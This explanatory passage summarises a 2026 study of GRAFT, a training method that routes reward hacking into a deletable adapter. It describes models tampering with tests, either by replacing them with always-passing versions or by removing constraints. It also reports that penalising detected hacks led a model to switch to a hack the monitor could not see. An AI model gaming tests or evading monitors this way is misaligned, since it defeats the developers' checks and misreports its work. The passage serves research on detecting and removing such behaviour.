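Instead of searching for a behaviour after training, a developer can try to decide in advance where the model will store it. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, published such a method, GRAFT, in October 2026. It freezes the base model and adds two adapters, one for wanted behaviour ("retain") and one for unwanted behaviour ("forget"). Both are active while the model writes its rollouts. A monitor then looks for hacks:

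1. If the monitor flags a response, only the forget adapter learns from it, with a doubled gradient.
2. If the monitor doesn't flag it, both adapters learn from it.
3. The retain adapter also does some training alone, so that it works without its partner. Depending on the experiment, it uses separate tasks, the same tasks with a penalty for flagged hacks, or a small sample of the training data.
4. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

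The monitor doesn't affect the rewards for responses written with both adapters active, so the model gains nothing by hiding a hack from it. Ward and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on a version of *Countdown-Code*, using a monitor that could detect only one kind of hack, in which the model replaces the test with one that always passes. When they penalised detected hacks in the ordinary way, the model stopped using that hack but removed a constraint from the test in about 26 percent of responses, and the monitor would have detected no hacking.

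With GRAFT, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38 percent of responses while both adapters were active. Deleting the forget adapter reduced all hacking to nearly zero. In a version of the task where hacking was impossible, the remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the base model. When both adapters learned from every response and the researchers deleted one afterwards, about 22 percent of responses were still hacks, so deleting an adapter doesn't by itself explain the drop in hacking under GRAFT. The averages cover eight runs for GRAFT and three for each alternative.

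The model never adopted hacks that the monitor couldn't detect during training, so the experiment doesn't show that the forget adapter absorbed them. The model already earned the reward with the detectable trick, so there was little incentive to find another. In some smaller experiments with a 135-million-weight model, undetectable hacks did appear throughout training, and deleting the adapter still reduced them. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget adapter may make such hacks likely enough that they produce only small updates outside the adapter, but they call their evidence for the possible mechanisms limited.

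They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and only a fifth of the hacks were labelled. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the GRAFT model hacked on none of 99 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. A model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked on about 30 percent. Without the prompt to cheat, GRAFT's advantage over most of the other methods was unclear. The training was supervised, with one run per method.

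Deleting one adapter can also remove useful skills, because unflagged responses train both. In some settings, models trained with GRAFT solved fewer problems than models trained with an ordinary penalty. If the full model comes to produce only hacks, the retain adapter has no honest examples to learn from. Omitting the retain adapter's separate training reduced performance on the intended task to near zero in two of the six small environments.

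Deleting a known set of weights removes the behaviour and leaves most of the wanted skill, which is stronger evidence of the behaviour's location than a list of changed weights. But the deletion doesn't explain how those weights produce a hack. The method also can't help a developer whose model has already learned to special-case the tests, unless they can repeat the training.
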